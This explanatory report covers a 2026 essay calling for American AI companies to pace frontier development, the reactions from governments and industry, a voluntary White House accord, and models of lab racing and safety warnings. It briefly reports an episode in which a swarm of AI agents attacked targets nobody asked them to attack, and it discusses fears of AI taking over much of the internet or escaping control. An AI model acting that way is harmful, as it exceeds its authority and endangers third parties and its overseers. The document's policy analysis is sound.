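Some of the other policies make persuasion harder, however. If a government withholds chips while warning that AI is too dangerous to build, its rival has an obvious reason to suspect the warning. Protecting model weights arouses much less suspicion, and it makes sense whether Chinese leaders are indifferent, sceptical or under pressure.

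## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies were building AI too fast to keep it safe, and he asked the US government to keep advanced chips from China. He wanted American companies to slow down together, but only as far as their lead over China allowed. The American president and the Chinese government both rejected the plan within days. By the end of the month, the leading companies had signed an agreement with the White House that did not limit how fast they could develop AI.

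### From the employees' statement to the essay

The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later had 1,171. Its signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked for the means to slow AI development but left open whether anyone should use them.

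John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because he thought the statement would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. This is useful to rivals under pressure because each may privately want to slow down but believe that the others don't. A public list of signatories makes that belief harder to hold.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His first post had 172 million views by the time *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it. Amodei's essay appeared four days later.

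Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

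He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei did not propose a halt. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
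2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

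### What Amodei assumed about rivals

Amodei treated American competitors as rivals under pressure from commercial incentives, which he blamed for a race to the bottom. He expected common limits to relieve that pressure. He also wanted governments to make the evaluators compulsory, so he wasn't relying on competitors' goodwill.

Amodei trusted China much less. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take the alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. If those projects succeeded anyway, they could "militarily dominate democracies". Democracies could therefore slow down only by the length of their lead.

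Chip controls were meant to lengthen that lead, which would leave more room to slow down. Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centers. He believed this would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

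In January, when a joint slowdown came up at Davos, Amodei had said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. According to Semafor's summary, his essay that month called for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies, but carefully. By September his view of China had hardly changed, but he was more worried about the danger and now separated an agreement among American companies from an agreement with China. His assumption about China, which had counted against slowing down at all, now only limited how far to go.

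That limit is hard to apply without knowing how long the lead is. Bauschard asks what China would be leading in, since one country can have the best model while another has more robots or factories. He also complains that Amodei expects AI to escape human control in one part of the essay and to obey governments in another. That criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei's passage on China covers both possibilities.

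### Who supported it and who objected

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Sam Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also counts leaders at Google as supporters. This fits Demis Hassabis's answer at Davos that he would probably back a pause if every other company did.

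One would expect all this from companies under pressure. It also required little of them, because nobody had yet offered them an agreement they could sign.

Trump dismissed the idea the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), and that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). By Monday he was calling the warnings a "sick conspiracy" (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*, 2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*, 2026).

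If Trump means what he says, he is a sceptical rival who also puts a very high value on winning, and either attitude can ruin an agreement. A Chinese official could have found plenty of signs that week that the United States would build AI whatever anyone else did. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

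China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as White House policy, when the White House had just rejected it. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts said that both American camps wanted to contain China.

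Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, made the more substantial criticism that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while advocating measures to hold China back. Amodei loses little by offending Chinese leaders if they are determined to race, but if they are sceptical or under pressure, the chip demands gave them a reason to ignore the accompanying warning.

At least one Chinese AI researcher sounded as if competition was pushing him to race. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote on 13 September that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would still advance, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". But he also said he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

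### A gift to China, or to Anthropic?

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Leavy would be right that the plan helps China if American companies stopped for longer than their lead and Chinese companies kept going. Amodei had ruled that out in principle, but overestimating the lead could still cause it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States should protect its lead in computing power rather than its lead in months. It has about nine times China's computing power for AI, and as AI takes over research, having more computing power is increasingly like having more researchers. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and make up the lost time later. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its chips when American companies can't, or export controls collapsing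 during the slowdown. The collapse of export controls seems the more serious risk, because the US government has already reopened some chip sales.

Other critics thought the plan would protect Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Amodei wanted to consolidate control over AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself.

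A common speed limit favors whoever is ahead when it starts, since everyone keeps their place. That is a good reason for someone other than the leader to write the rules, but it is weak evidence that the danger is invented, especially since Amodei's rivals at OpenAI and xAI would have been accepting second place or worse.

### The summit and the Accord

Trump hosted Xi Jinping for a state visit the following week. During the visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but neither country agreed to slow its AI development.

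The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Gan, each company promised four layers of control:

- internal checks on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- a team to make sure that the checks work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
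- an independent board committee to oversee the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

Sixteen days earlier, Trump had dismissed the people predicting disaster. The Accord let him support safety measures without accepting that the danger justified slowing development. A sceptical government may well agree to precautions that don't seem to set it back in the race. The companies could also all sign at once, so none had to go first.

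### What has happened since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limiting how quickly companies can use new models to build better ones. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he supported a pause, provided it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if his main objection is to pausing while China continues.

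The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes the opposite order. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and the Party seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the companies resume, but as slowly as they can without losing.

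Amodei wants proof about the rival before he will pause, while Lifland would pause partly to get that proof. Pausing first makes more sense if the pause is shorter than the American lead, because it would show how Chinese developers behave when nobody is racing them, and the US would lose little if they carried on. It is much riskier if the pause lasts several years, as Lifland thinks safety requires.

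Anthropic's own first steps are small by comparison. Lifland estimates the following delays, all of them medians from very uncertain forecasts:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait before using a new model for research | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

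Anthropic's other measure, delaying a training run by six weeks, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

The usual objection to such steps is that one company's restraint is pointless if its rivals don't follow. Gan's model quantifies this objection. Three AI labs go through a *takeoff*, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research into new capabilities. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so a lab decides only how much computing power to devote to capabilities research. Quadrupling that computing power doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

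Danger comes both from having a capable model and from training a stronger one, and safety knowledge reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down gives this knowledge time to build up, but it also means more months with models that are already dangerous.

If a catastrophe happens at any lab, all three labs lose everything they have. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

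Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the *cumulative hazard*, the total hazard over the whole takeoff, before a lab will accept the delay. Under a rule common to all labs, the reduction must be 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for getting the profits a month later. A racing lab requires 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the other 7.5 come from the fear of losing ground in the contest.

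If *H* is the cumulative hazard, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. In the baseline, the labs use half their computing power for capabilities, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the best common rule, they use 0.06% for capabilities, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%.

When one lab alone drops to 0.06%, the other two go from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. The other two slow down out of self-interest, because each now has about an even chance at the prize instead of one in three and so has more to lose from a catastrophe.

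Gan doesn't give the result for rivals who ignore the restraint altogether, but it follows from the model's assumption that each lab contributes a third of the hazard. A lab racing at 50% has an *H* of 1.386, and a lab at 0.06% has an *H* of 0.060. With two of the first kind and one of the second, the total is

⅔ × 1.386 + ⅓ × 0.060 = 0.944,

which makes the risk about 61%. So about three quarters of the benefit of one lab's restraint remains even if its rivals don't respond at all. If both rivals went to the maximum of 95% instead, the risk would still fall, to about 68%.

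| Policy | Rivals' research share | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows, rivals go to the maximum* | 95% | 68% |
| One slows, rivals ignore it* | 50% | 61% |
| One slows, rivals respond as Gan predicts | 35% | 57% |
| Two slow, the third ignores it* | 50% | 39% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

*Calculated from Gan's figures.

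The rule that adds at most 12 months is close to Amodei's plan, in which American companies slow down together but only by the length of their lead. Even with a full year's lead, the risk is 47%, nearly eight times the risk without the deadline. In this model, assuming that China won't slow down raises the risk by about 41 percentage points, not counting any risk from China's own systems.

A lab that exercises restraint lowers its chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth if rivals respond as Gan predicts, or by 29% if they ignore its restraint, so a lab that cares only about its own profits will race.

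A careful developer also counts the harm to everyone else. If it adds that harm to its own losses, without discounting it for time, it should choose restraint when the harm exceeds about 27% of the expected value, if nothing went wrong, of a lab level with its rivals. If the rivals won't respond, the figure rises to about 50%. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously will put the harm far above either figure, so assuming that the rivals are reckless raises the threshold for restraint but doesn't change the decision.

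These results rest on two assumptions that favor restraint: the hazards of different labs add up, and no lab is safer than another. If the danger came only from the fastest lab, as in Polborn's model, restraint that rivals ignored would leave the risk at 75%. The calculation also leaves out any harm from a bad winner, so it is a better guide to rivalry among American companies than to rivalry with China. Restraint may also make rivals speed up. Gan finds that a little restraint by one lab would have this effect if the prize were smaller relative to what a lab is worth without it.

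The inputs are assumptions for a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend 50% on capabilities, then set the strength of the contest to match. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the best common rule lowers that risk to 3.8%, and one lab's restraint would lower it to about 18.5% even if the others did not follow.

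### When a warning speeds up a rival

A company that warns of danger may give away its own progress. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview helped defenders fix flaws in their software, but it also revealed to competitors that such a model existed. Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem. A lab finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and either publishes a warning or stays silent. A warning lets others put protections in place. It doesn't mention the lab's progress, but advanced labs find such evidence more often, so a rival deciding whether to speed up can take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind. That gives the rival a reason to speed up, although the confirmed danger makes doing so less attractive.

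An invented example shows when a lab does better by staying silent. Suppose that 60% of the labs with such evidence are advanced, and that a rival will speed up if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that it faces an advanced lab. Publishing a warning gains a lab 2, minus an amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If the rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 1.

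If the rival always sped up after a warning, no advanced lab would warn. The rival would then know that every warning came from a less advanced lab, and it would have no reason to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after about 31% of warnings. An advanced lab loses 1.25 on average from this, so it warns only when the cost is below 0.75. That happens 7.5% of the time, compared with 20% if it had no rival to fear. A less advanced lab warns about 17% of the time, so the public is less likely to hear a warning from an advanced lab.

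A more reckless rival makes this worse. A rival that cares little about the danger and will speed up at a 30% chance does so after 38% of warnings, and an advanced lab warns only 4.6% of the time. But a rival worried enough to need a chance above 60% never speeds up, and the lab loses nothing by warning.

If paying labs to report doubles the value of a warning to 4, both kinds of lab warn twice as often, but the rival also speeds up after twice as large a share of warnings, so it speeds up four times as often overall. Ding proves that voluntary warnings still make an accident less likely on balance when a lab's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, because such a lab warns only if the protection outweighs the extra haste. This guarantee no longer holds when labs also receive outside rewards for warning.

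The model fits the Mythos announcement better than Amodei's essay. The essay gave defenders no specific flaw to fix, and competitors could already see much of Anthropic's progress in published test results. Some evidence suggests that companies react to such news. OpenAI reported that it began work on a famous mathematics problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

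### Whether the Accord can slow the race

Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed under the Accord. Each lab can still choose how much to spend on capabilities and gains as much as before from getting ahead, so it will still refuse any delay that lowers the hazard by less than 8.3 points a month. Turning the Accord's four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change these incentives. Labs wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to slow down either, because each would gain by breaking it.

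Audits could still make the race safer by pushing labs to do more safety work. If all three labs used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the labs would respond by racing harder, raising the share they use for capabilities from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same share for safety would reduce the risk to about 4%.

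The best argument for the Accord is the fall of 21 percentage points. That is slightly more than one lab achieves by practically leaving the race, and no lab has to give up its chance at the prize. But the Accord doesn't require any particular level of spending on safety, so this fall is what audits could achieve if they were demanding.

The Accord could also help make a speed limit possible, because enforcing one requires knowing what companies are building, and outside auditors could find out. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. The Accord doesn't require companies to publish their audits, which makes it harder for the public to judge them. But confidentiality has an advantage in Ding's model, because rivals speed up after a smaller share of public warnings when a lab can report a danger through a narrower private channel.

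In Gan's model, the race would also slow if every lab immediately published all its discoveries about capabilities. None could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace of the best common rule. But actual companies publish late and keep some research private, and anything they published would also reach foreign rivals. A government that assumes those rivals are reckless is unlikely to allow full, immediate publication.
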